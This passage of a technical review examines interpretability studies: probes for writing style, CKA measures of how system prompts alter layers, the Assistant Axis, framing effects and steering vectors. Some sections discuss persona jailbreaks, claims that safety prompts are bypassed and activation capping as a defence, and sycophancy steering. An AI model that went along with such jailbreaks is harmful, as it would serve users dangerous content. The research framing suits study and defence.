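Zhang and colleagues could read style from the earliest layers, but Sarfati and colleagues could not, although both used the last token. The difference is most likely due to how the texts ended.

Sarfati and colleagues cut each novel into pieces of a fixed length, up to 128 tokens, so a piece could end in a comma, an article or half a word. A comma from George Eliot's *Silas Marner* enters the model as the same vector as a comma from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, so a probe has little evidence of style until attention has added information from the preceding words. Accuracy rose with the number of layers and the length of the excerpt, as one would expect if the last token's vector accumulated information from its context. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. In Qwen3-14B, Melville's *Pierre* and Austen's *Emma* were well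 separated in deep layers with long excerpts.

Zhang and colleagues used complete headlines, paper titles and tweets in their experiment. If one writer tends to end with an exclamation mark and the machine-written versions end with a full stop, the last token distinguishes them before any attention takes place. That would make an AUC above 0.85 in the first layers much less surprising. The main text doesn't report how often the endings differed, so this explanation is a guess, but a researcher could test it by removing the final punctuation or by measuring at a fixed token added to every text.

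The rise with depth is harder to interpret. The main text doesn't describe a held-out set or rescaling of the activations. A probe trained without a weight penalty and scored on its training texts would probably have reached an AUC of 1 at every layer, so the lower scores suggest that the researchers used held-out texts, a penalty or both. If they used a penalty without rescaling, the growth of activations with depth could explain part of the rise.

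### Distance is not readability

Cintas and colleagues' result is often easy to misread as "a probe can detect personas only in the final third". What they measured was how far apart two groups of activations were, and a probe's success depends on distance relative to spread. If the groups form two round clouds with spread $\sigma$ and centres $\delta$ apart, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

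where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Centres 0.4 apart with a spread of 0.1 allow 98% accuracy. Centres 27 apart with a spread of 27 allow only 69%.

Cintas and colleagues drew on 14 sets of model-written statements about personality, ethics and politics. For agreeableness, one statement recommends treating everyone with kindness, and another describes rudely insisting on one's own way. In each of five runs, they sampled 100 statements of each kind, compressed the activations to their principal components (the axes along which they vary most), and measured the distance between the groups. They also computed silhouette scores, which take spread into account. For a statement at average distance $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the other, the silhouette is

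$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged. For agreeableness, the two measures gave these results:

| Model | Distance, layer 1 | Distance, layer 31 | Silhouette, layer 1 | Silhouette, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.40 | 27.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Granite-7B | 0.29 | 17.62 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 5.40 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

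Distance grew about fiftyfold or more in all three models. In Mistral, however, the silhouette fell for all 14 traits and beliefs. The groups moved apart in absolute terms but overlapped more relative to their spread. Distances can also depend on a few extreme values. In the last layer of Granite, the distance was 17.3 for cultural relativism and 27,948 for virtue ethics.

The evidence for a late effect is stronger in Llama-3. Cintas and colleagues used Deep Scan to search for activation coordinates with unusual values on statements that fit a trait. For agreeableness, the coordinates in layer 1 picked out only 25% of the matching statements, and about half of the statements they picked out were matches. In layer 31, both figures exceeded 99%. This is evidence of a large difference between the bottom and the top of the model, but it doesn't show where in between the change happened.

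Even in Llama-3, the result concerns the content of statements more than their style. "I enjoy social events" and "I am quiet" could have the same register, so separating them in late layers gives little evidence about where the model represents a sociable tone.

### Why discourse relations fade earlier

As Eichin and colleagues recount, Koto and colleagues (2021) probed the token representations of several pretrained models for discourse coherence. Kurfalı and Östling (2021) extended these tests to multilingual models.

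Eichin and colleagues broadened the range to 23 models and 13 languages by mapping the labels of several linguistic theories onto one set of 17 relations. They also switched to measuring attention weights, taking the largest weight in each attention head within the first stretch of text, within the second, and between the two. A layer with $H$ heads therefore supplied $3H$ numbers, which a small neural network used to predict the relation.

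Given the attention weights from every layer, the probe on Aya-23-35B reached about 58% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for a separate system trained for the task. When the probe used one layer at a time, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, roughly a third of the way up a 40-layer model. In later layers it fell by about 5 to 10% for the Romance and Germanic languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. It recovered somewhat in the last layer for Turkish, Thai and Chinese. Accuracy peaked around layers 5 to 15 for relations that organise a text or manage its topic, and around layers 10 to 20 for contrast and similar relations.

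Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on, but not what it takes from them or what the residual stream holds. If heads in layer 12 combine two sentences and record in the stream that they contrast, later layers can use that information without attending from one sentence to the other again. The attention probe would then do worse in layer 30, even though the relation was still easy to read from the residual stream. Its decline therefore doesn't conflict with the rising scores for authorship, and it is no reason to expect formality to become harder to read in the same layers.

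### What else a probe may have detected

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every text in one class came from a person and every text in the other came from GPT-3.5, so the probe could succeed by detecting machine authorship without learning anything about the particular user.

Sarfati and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write novels in a nineteenth-century style, and linear probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, separated the two models' prose. Distinguishing human writing from GPT-3.5's is probably easier.

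Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that their method picks up individual habits. For a user who wrote parenting headlines, they computed the mean difference between the user's texts and the machine-written ones. The tokens closest to that vector included a colon, "for", "What" and the "ips" of "Tips", which match headlines such as "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". But the example involves one user and a mean-difference vector, so it doesn't show what the probes relied on for users in general. One further test would be to train a probe to distinguish one user from GPT-3.5, then try it on a second user and GPT-3.5. It should fail if it has learned the first user's style and succeed if it has learned to detect machine-written text. Another would be to train probes to distinguish two users who write about the same subjects.

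The novels raise a different problem, because a probe could recognise a book by its characters and subject matter. Sample excerpts from *Silas Marner* mention Silas, Mr. Macey and the loom, and a probe that learned these words would do well on unseen excerpts from the same book. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens in every excerpt, accuracy was 97%. It was 95% when they kept blocks of four tokens together and 92% with blocks of 32. The probe evidently needed vocabulary and very little syntax, but that vocabulary could have been the author's favourite words or the characters' names.

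The paper's strongest evidence for style comes from the errors of a more flexible probe, which identified which of 13 books a 128-token excerpt came from with 75% accuracy at the last layer. It confused Austen's three novels with one another far more often (37.5%) than with other authors' books (1.5%). Character names can't explain this, since they differ from novel to novel. Subject matter might, because Austen's novels share a social world. For Melville, whose *Moby Dick* and *Pierre* have much less in common, the figures were 6.6% and 2.1%.

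A test with translations also suggests that probes separate authors more by subject matter than by style. A probe trained to tell Flaubert from Hugo in French scored 79% in French and 82% on English translations of the same novels. Accuracy was between 63% and 65% on pairs that involved Zola. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the geometric relations between authors hold across languages. Some of Flaubert's style may survive in English, but the probe could be relying on the people, places and plot, which stay the same when a translator replaces almost every word.

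### When counting words does better

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) studies how cautiously models interpret a user's mild distress. The researchers wrote 653 scenarios, each in a plain version and five framings, such as a clinical note or a mental health support setting. They gave these to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and labelled each answer as restrained or as reading more into the user's state than the user had said.

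They then trained probes to predict this label from the activation at the last token of the answer. They compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words and word pairs in the prompt, giving more weight to those that appeared in fewer prompts. Across the models, the balanced accuracies were:

| Test | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with randomly shuffled labels | 0.50–0.52 |
| Probe on a framing absent from training | 0.73–0.83 |
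| Word counts from the prompt | 0.89–0.94 |

Word counts predict the behaviour because the prompt's framing strongly affects the answer. According to the appendix, 96% of Gemma-9B's answers to clinical notes read too much into the user's state, compared with 35% for the plain version. (The main text gives 63% for the clinical notes, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) If the appendix's figures are correct, a classifier could predict Gemma's behaviour very well just by detecting the phrase "Patient reports". A probe could do the same, and its accuracy would then show only that the activations contain the wording of the prompt, not that they contain a representation of caution.

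The comparison is not quite fair to the probes, because Bedoui and colleagues tested them on unseen framings but don't report doing so for the word counts, which would probably do worse without the familiar phrases. But the probes also had an advantage, because the activation at the last token of the answer can carry information about both the prompt and the finished answer, while the word counts came only from the prompt.

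The scores for unseen framings were still well above chance, so the activations contain some information about caution that carries over between framings. But the scores were only 0.52 to 0.69 when layers were grouped by depth, perhaps because this averaged strong layers with weaker ones. Scores were highest in the middle layers for Gemma-2B and towards the end for Phi-3.5, while the curves for the two small Qwen models were fairly flat. These results don't identify a layer where caution is generally easiest to read.

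### Better controls

Bedoui and colleagues shuffled the labels, which can reveal information leaking from the training set to the test set. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every confound, so the test cannot rule confounds out. For example, a probe that relies entirely on characters' names would also fall to 0.5.

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by recognising words. Researchers randomly assign each distinct word that appears at the measured token to one of two classes, so every comma might be class A and every "the" class B. These labels stay the same in the test set, so the probe can succeed by identifying the word. Researchers subtract the probe's score on this task from its score on style. Suppose a probe reaches 90% on formality at both layer 2 and layer 20, but its control score is 88% at layer 2 and 60% at layer 20. The difference is 2 points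 at layer 2 and 30 at layer 20, so only the later layer offers much evidence of anything beyond word recognition.

Holding out whole templates or sources controls for confounds more directly. For prompts, this means testing on a framing that never appeared in training, preferably with new scenarios too. Bedoui and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario together in their ordinary cross-validation, but they don't say whether they also did so when testing unseen framings. For novels, a researcher could train on *Emma* and *Moby Dick*, then test on *Sense and Sensibility* and *Pierre*. A probe that relied on references to whales to distinguish Melville from Austen would do poorly on the second pair. A classifier based on word counts should be tested on the same held-out texts to show how much the activations add.

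It would be wrong to remove every effect of vocabulary, though, because choosing "purchase" over "buy" is part of what makes a text formal. Sarfati and colleagues report that Lyu and colleagues (2023) found directions for formality and lexical complexity in a pretrained model's embedding space, which suggests that simple probes can read some of this information. Passages with the same content in several styles, like those Cheng and Kriegeskorte used, keep the subject constant but let word choice vary. A probe's score on those passages would be better evidence about formality than its ability to tell one novel from another.

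Testing on new sources may also change which layers look best. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) found that using all of a transformer's layers made authorship attribution more robust on texts from unfamiliar domains. Keeping only the layer that scores highest on familiar texts may therefore discard information that would help on new ones.

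## How persona, format and safety instructions change the layers

Usama and Chang tried to measure how much many kinds of instruction alter a model's processing, which a probe cannot show because it only tests whether style is readable at a layer. They gave 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 queries under 20 system prompts, and compared each run with one that had no system prompt. Instructions about persona and format changed far more layers than instructions about safety. Usama and Chang infer that models register safety prompts without really acting on them, and that this helps explain why users can so often bypass such prompts, but this inference is much less well supported than their ranking of the instructions.

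### Penetration depth

Usama and Chang averaged each layer's CKA scores over the queries and counted the layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. Penetration depth is the share of layers counted as changed, so a prompt that changes 16 of a model's 32 layers has a penetration depth of 50%.

There are four prompts in each of five categories. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

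| Category | Example | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

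The gap between persona and safety also appeared in the largest models. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, the figures were 81.5% for persona and 9.1% for safety, and in Qwen-2.5-72B they were 33.0% and 5.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the gap, because the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8).

Penetration also varied within the persona category, from 36.2% for a kindergarten teacher to 47.8% for the grumpy old man, 54.5% for a Python programmer and 61.2% for a Shakespearean actor. Usama and Chang suggest that penetration grows with the distance between the requested register and the model's usual one. The results fit that explanation, but they cover only four personas, and three of the prompts also include an instruction about the output. The actor must use iambic pentameter, the programmer must write only code, and the teacher must explain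 everything simply. The two personas with the strictest instructions had the highest penetration, so part of the variation may come from format.

The grumpy old man's prompt contains no such output instruction and still changed nearly half the layers, which suggests that voice alone can have a large effect. But the domain prompts also assign roles without output instructions, such as a cardiologist or a French-trained chef, and their average effect was only about half that of the persona prompts. Testing every role with every output instruction could separate the two influences.

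### Models differ in how much changes, and where

Overall penetration ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (one layer of 28) to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B (22 of 32). These totals are hard to interpret. The paper's method section describes a model's overall score as the average penetration depth of its 20 prompts. If so, the format, domain and minimal prompts for LLaMA-3.1-70B, which scored 64.2% overall, would have to average about 77%. That is very unlikely, since minimal prompts have very little effect in other models.

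The caption to the list of models instead describes counting the layers whose average CKA is below 0.95. If that average is also taken across prompts, a few disruptive prompts can bring a layer below the threshold. For example, four prompts with a CKA of 0.70 and sixteen with a CKA of 1 average 0.94, so the layer counts as changed even though most prompts did not affect it.

Model size doesn't predict penetration. In the Qwen-2.5 family, penetration rose from 3.6% at 1.5 billion parameters to 18.8% at 14 billion, but only to 20.1% at 72 billion. In the LLaMA family, it rose from 35.7% at 3 billion to 59.4% at 8 billion and 64.2% at 70 billion. But the three LLaMA models differ in more than size, because the smallest belongs to a later release and the 8-billion model is Nemotron-Nano, a derivative with extra training for reasoning. In Gemma 2, penetration was about the same at 2 billion parameters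 (46.2%) as at 9 billion (45.2%).

The location of the change varied even more. Usama and Chang looked for the step between layers where CKA fell most steeply. This step came in the first 6% of the model's depth in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters. By this measure, instructions do not take effect at a common relative depth. Some of the variation may come from differences in chat templates. Some templates insert a default system message when the developer supplies none, so "no system prompt" may not mean the same thing for every model.

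### Do models ignore safety prompts?

Usama and Chang's queries can't establish their claim that safety prompts are reliably "seen" but not deeply "acted upon". The 100 queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. "Respond in iambic pentameter" applies to every question, but "Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information" doesn't change how a model should answer a question about the boiling point of water. Even a safety prompt that worked perfectly would probably have a low penetration depth on these queries. A fairer test would use dangerous requests and examine the cases where adding the safety prompt turned an answer into a refusal.

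The 0.95 cut-off may make the contrast look sharper than it is. CKA for identical prompts averages 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cut-off is about 16 standard deviations below the average, not about 300 as the paper states. That is still more than enough to rule out noise in the layers that count as changed. But a layer with a CKA of 0.98 counts as unchanged, even though it is more than five standard deviations below the average.

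Small changes also have a disproportionately small effect on CKA, because CKA is at its maximum when nothing has changed and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum. Usama and Chang prove that, for small changes, the drop in CKA is at most roughly proportional to the square of the change's size. Suppose a persona prompt lowers CKA to 0.84 at every layer, and a safety prompt changes the activations in the same pattern but by half as much. The safety prompt then lowers CKA by about 0.04 instead of 0.16, to 0.96. Halving the size of the change therefore reduces the penetration depth from 100% for the persona prompt to 0% for the safety prompt.

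The claim that models "see" safety prompts rests on probes. At each layer of the 14 smaller models, Usama and Chang trained a probe to identify a system prompt's category from the change in activation when the prompt was added. The paper doesn't specify which token's activation was used. Accuracy exceeded 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for chance. But the test data contained the same 19 prompts as the training data, apparently paired with different queries. A probe could therefore memorise each prompt's category without detecting anything that safety prompts have in common. Training on three prompts from each category and testing on the fourth would be more informative.

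A model may still be using an instruction when probe accuracy is high and CKA is near 1. A shift shared by every token would produce both results, and a fixed shift can change behaviour, as in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's test of counting people.

Usama and Chang also compared three restrictive safety prompts with a permissive one, "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." Across layers, the CKA scores for the two kinds of prompt had an average correlation of 0.997, and Usama and Chang concluded that both kinds engage near-identical computational pathways. But CKA doesn't measure the direction of a change, so opposite changes can get the same score.

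The correlation can be high even when the changes differ in size. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 over three layers correlate perfectly with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The paper also doesn't report the correlation between safety and persona prompts, which would be high too if CKA dips at the same layers of a model whatever the prompt.

Usama and Chang checked CKA against Procrustes distance and report almost perfect agreement (a correlation of 0.99), but both measures ignore shared shifts. Cosine similarity, which can detect them, had a correlation with CKA of only 0.03. Usama and Chang treat cosine similarity as a negative control because it doesn't capture relations among tokens, but it might also have been detecting changes that CKA misses.

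### The tests of behaviour

Usama and Chang used activation patching to test whether the changed layers affect the output. In each model, they replaced the activations of the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from the run without a system prompt. They then did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. The models answered ten requests for Python code, such as a function to reverse a string, and a script used indentation, brackets and keywords to calculate the share of output lines that looked like code.

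In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most changed layers altered this share more than patching the least changed layers did. In the three largest models, the share moved by more than 0.42 for the most changed layers and by less than 0.03 for the least changed. This is some evidence that the changed layers matter for the format of code, but the result is to be expected, since replacing an activation with a very different one usually has a larger effect than replacing it with a similar one. The test didn't measure refusal, caution or tone. Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed, but it had only one layer below the cut-off, so at most one of its five "affected" layers can have been below it.

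Usama and Chang also measured how much each model's replies varied across the 20 prompts, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Models with deeper penetration gave more varied replies, with a rank correlation of 0.761 over the 17 models. Without the format prompts, which change the wording almost by definition, the correlation was 0.645.

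This correlation is across models, six of which belong to one family. It doesn't show that, within a model, prompts that change fewer layers have less effect. ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of whether a safety prompt works, because a prompt that turned one dangerous answer in a hundred into a refusal would barely change the score.

Despite these objections, the ranking of prompts holds for ordinary questions. In several model families, persona and format instructions rearrange the relations among tokens in many more layers than general safety instructions do. No one has tested what a safety prompt does inside the model when a request is dangerous, so the proposed explanation of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) is still a hypothesis.

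### A direction for the default character

Research on the default character of chat models shows how much a shared shift can change behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost", they wrote five system prompts and collected answers to 240 questions. They kept the answers that expressed the role well enough and averaged the residual stream over the response tokens. They also computed this average for the model's default character. The Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted.

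The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, with the default character close to them. This direction had a cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis of more than 0.60 at every layer and more than 0.71 at the middle layer. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0. The contrast between the assistant and other characters is therefore a major source of variation at every layer of these models. But the similarity at a layer doesn't show whether the model uses the direction there.

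Lu and colleagues also ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's replies through the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, and found nearly identical main directions. They conclude that these directions probably come from the original training on general text. The result also means that a model can show the pattern just by processing text written in these voices, so a position on the axis may partly reflect the style of the preceding text.

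Steering gives better evidence that the axis affects behaviour. Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activation of every token at a middle layer. When they steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end, told it to act as an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo, and it didn't name its developer. With stronger steering in this direction, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign the model a dangerous persona, which had succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases without steering.

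This intervention changed the model's identity, style and safety, but CKA at the steered layer would not have detected it. A CKA score near 1 is therefore not evidence that a change at that layer has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Lu and colleagues then tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when an activation is too far from the assistant end. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the lowest position allowed, the rule is

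$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

If $\tau$ is 10, the rule adds $6v$ to an activation whose position along the axis is 4 and leaves an activation at 12 unchanged. The best setting reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

The most useful layers for capping were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, roughly 70% to 90% of the way through the models. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers at once. The researchers chose these ranges for their balance of safety and ability, so late layers may have worked best because changes there do less damage to other skills. The result helps in choosing where to intervene, but it doesn't show in which layer a persona arises.

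A model can also leave its default character without being told to. In simulated conversations, all three models drifted away from the assistant end when the topic was emotional problems or AI consciousness, but stayed near it when the topic was coding. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position.

### Why one vector can't replace a persona prompt

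If a persona corresponds to a direction, the model might compute that direction once, at the end of the prompt, and write the whole reply from it. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested something close to this with prompts such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". He compared four versions of each prompt: a neutral persona with a neutral task, the persona alone, the task alone, and both together. If $h_{XB}$, $h_{BY}$ and $h_{BB}$ are the activations for persona only, task only and neither, then adding the two separate effects to the neutral activation predicts the activation for the full prompt:

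$$h_{BB} + (h_{XB}-h_{BB}) + (h_{BY}-h_{BB})$$

Xu replaced the real activation at one layer with this prediction and measured how much the model's probabilities changed over the next ten tokens. He used KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. At the last prompt token of Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 26 layers, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Two small Qwen models also had low values in the early and middle layers. He concludes that persona and task combine by simple addition in those layers.

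The low values in early layers are weak evidence for this, because the persona text was still in the prompt. Whatever a researcher inserts at the last token in layer 6, attention heads in the remaining 20 layers can still use that text. A separate test by Xu shows how much this matters. Xu gave the model 24 combinations of a detailed persona and a task, intervened at the last prompt token in layer 14, and checked whether the reply contained words typical of the persona, such as "redundancy" for an engineer.

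| Condition | Replies with at least one persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced by the additive prediction | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's effect did no more damage than inserting a prediction that included it. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't need the persona information at this one position, but it can't show that the prediction carries the persona.

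Measurements of direction better support the idea that persona and task effects add up. At layer 14, with the detailed personas, the predicted and actual changes had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 at the last prompt token. However, both changes are measured from the same neutral activation, so even four activations that varied independently would give about 0.58. Persona and task effects do seem to add up approximately, but less closely than 0.82 suggests.

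Xu also removed the detailed persona from the prompt and tried to restore its effect by inserting activations. Without intervention, the median divergence from the reply to the full prompt was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 reduced it to 2.84, and even the real activation from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64. Inserting the prediction at up to nine layers didn't help. The last prompt token evidently holds only a small part of the information needed to restore the persona's effect. The model keeps attending to the persona's words as it writes, so the activations at those words matter throughout the reply.

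### When framing changes a decision

Wording can also affect a model's choice without any instruction about persona or style. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B two-option decisions in medicine, law, ethics and personal relationships. They rewrote each case to emphasise a particular value, make consequences seem near or distant, or make one option more vivid. They also measured how often ordinary paraphrases changed a model's decision.

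| Rewriting | Decisions changed by framing | Decisions changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a value | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Near or distant consequences | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vividness | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Vividness had no more effect than paraphrase. Values had a much larger effect, but some of the rewrites don't clearly preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out the harm.

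Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where framing takes effect. This method applies the model's final output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to show which tokens that activation already makes likely. At the token where the model chooses between two options, they measured how far framing had shifted its preference. They compared cases where the final decision changed with cases where it didn't. The difference stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few. For value framing, a smaller difference appeared from the middle of the network.

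They take the late rise as a sign that framing doesn't alter the model's intermediate representations of meaning. But they sorted the cases by the final decision, so a difference was bound to appear by the end. The logit lens also detects only information in the form that the output matrix uses, and earlier layers may hold the framing in another form.

To reduce the effect, they applied projection removal at the last prompt token, at 60% to 70% of the model's depth. This subtracts the parts of the activation that lie along four directions associated with timing and vividness. They combined it with a steering vector and a prompt about core values. In Llama, the full method reduced the rate of decision changes caused by the timing frames from 30.2% to 13.3%. With only the steering vector and the prompt, the rate was 45.6%. Information about the framing had therefore probably reached the last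 prompt token, in a form that affected the decision, well before the last few layers.

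## Steering vectors for style and the choice of layer

Hwang and colleagues reduced the effect of framing by combining steering vectors with projection removal, the two standard ways of changing behaviour through activations. Researchers can use either method to test whether changing a layer's activations changes the style of the answer, which they can't do with probes or CKA scores. They usually try several layers and keep the one that works best. But the best layer depends on how they built the vector, how strongly they applied it and how they scored the result, so it is a poor guide to where the model forms the style.

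### The procedure

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. The researcher collects contrasting material, such as a few hundred questions under both "Answer playfully" and "Answer formally", or a set of playful texts and a set of formal ones.
2. The model processes this material, and the researcher saves the residual stream after each layer, either at one token or averaged over several. Subtracting the formal average from the playful average gives one mean-difference vector per layer.
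3. The researcher chooses a layer and a strength, ideally by trying several of each on prompts that played no part in building the vector.
4. While the model answers a new prompt, the researcher adds the vector, multiplied by the strength, to the activations at that layer.
5. A person, a classifier or another language model scores the answers for the trait and for fluency, because a vector that is too strong produces nonsense.

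The kind of style a steering vector represents depends on the text used to compute it. Labelled texts give a vector for the style of what the model reads, and contrasting instructions give one for the style a user requests. Averaging activations over the model's own replies also captures the style it produced. Steering with the vector then tests whether it affects the style of new replies.

Studies also differ in which tokens they add the vector to. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, computes the vector from activations averaged over whole answers but adds it only at the last prompt token and at each token the model generates. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) includes a baseline that computes the vector from activations at the second-to-last token and adds it at every position. Steering every position also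 changes how the model processes the question, which may account for part of the effect on the answer.

Style is harder to score than many other traits. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, point out that most studies of steering vectors use multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. A vector that makes a model choose option A more often may not change the tone of a paragraph. They therefore tested how steering affects free-form summaries, including their sentiment and readability.

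### Adding a vector and removing a direction

If $h$ is an activation, $v$ the steering vector and $\alpha$ the strength, addition is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

For projection removal, the researcher first scales the vector to length 1, giving $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$, and then applies

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

The number $h\cdot\hat v$ is the activation's position along the direction, and removal sets it to zero.

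Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and that formal texts average (1, 2) and playful texts (4, 6). The steering vector is then (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector $\hat v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The formal average is at 2.2 along this direction, and the playful average is at 7.2. If the model's activation is (2, 1), its position is 2, close to the formal average. Adding the steering vector with a strength of 1 moves the activation to (5, 5), at position 7, close to the playful average.

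To make the model less playful, a researcher could subtract the vector or remove the direction:

| Starting activation | Starting position | After subtracting the vector | New position | After removing the direction | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, −3) | −3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Subtraction moves every activation back by 5, which works for the playful activation but pushes the formal one far past the formal average. Removal moves both to 0, which isn't neutral either, because formal texts average 2.2. A researcher who wants an ordinary formal tone might do better to set the position to 2.2.

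Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ran both tests on one way in which Llama-3.3-70B responds to requests. Adding the direction raised the rate of that behaviour from 0% to 86%. Removing it cut the natural rate by more than half, so the behaviour depends partly on the direction but can occur without it. A random direction of the same length had no effect, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result.

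### From a pair of words to a labelled collection

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, which needs only two short prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, and added the difference at a few positions in a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

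Turner and colleagues also tried a wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, an older model with 48 layers, and counted wedding-related words. The vector worked even at the first layer. It worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering, and less well at later layers. Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way up the model, although they write that middle layers work best, as earlier studies had found.

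A vector from one pair of prompts can also pick up whatever else differs between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair differ only in the token that gives the answer, so the question cancels out. The researchers added the vector at a single layer, at every position after the instruction, to steer behaviours such as sycophancy.

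Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, extended the approach to unpaired texts. They used restaurant reviews, Reddit comments with emotion labels, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. They computed each style's vector in Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, by subtracting the average activation over the other styles from the average over the target style. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours per dataset. They also tried using optimisation to find a vector that makes the model produce a given sentence, which took up to 150 hours even though they limited it to three layers and short texts.

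The vectors changed the tone of answers to 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork, but had almost no effect on answers to 50 factual questions. This may be due more to the questions than to the vectors, because an answer to "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" offers little opportunity to express joy.

Konen and colleagues' vector for positive sentiment came from restaurant reviews, and it added food as an unwanted topic. When they steered with it and asked about a typical family's day in 1980, the answer described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a varied dinner. This happened because averaging over many texts doesn't remove a topic that most of them share.

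### What readers notice

Konen and colleagues scored tone with automatic classifiers. Several of them later had people score it instead, in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). The later team built vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer of an "uncensored" variant of Llama-3-8B. They chose this variant because it responded best to steering in preliminary tests, so the standard model might respond less.

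The model answered 19 prompts at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35 for each emotion. Ten people rated the answers to each prompt, 190 people in all, on scales from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how comprehensible the text was. The average ratings for the target emotion were:

| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
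| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

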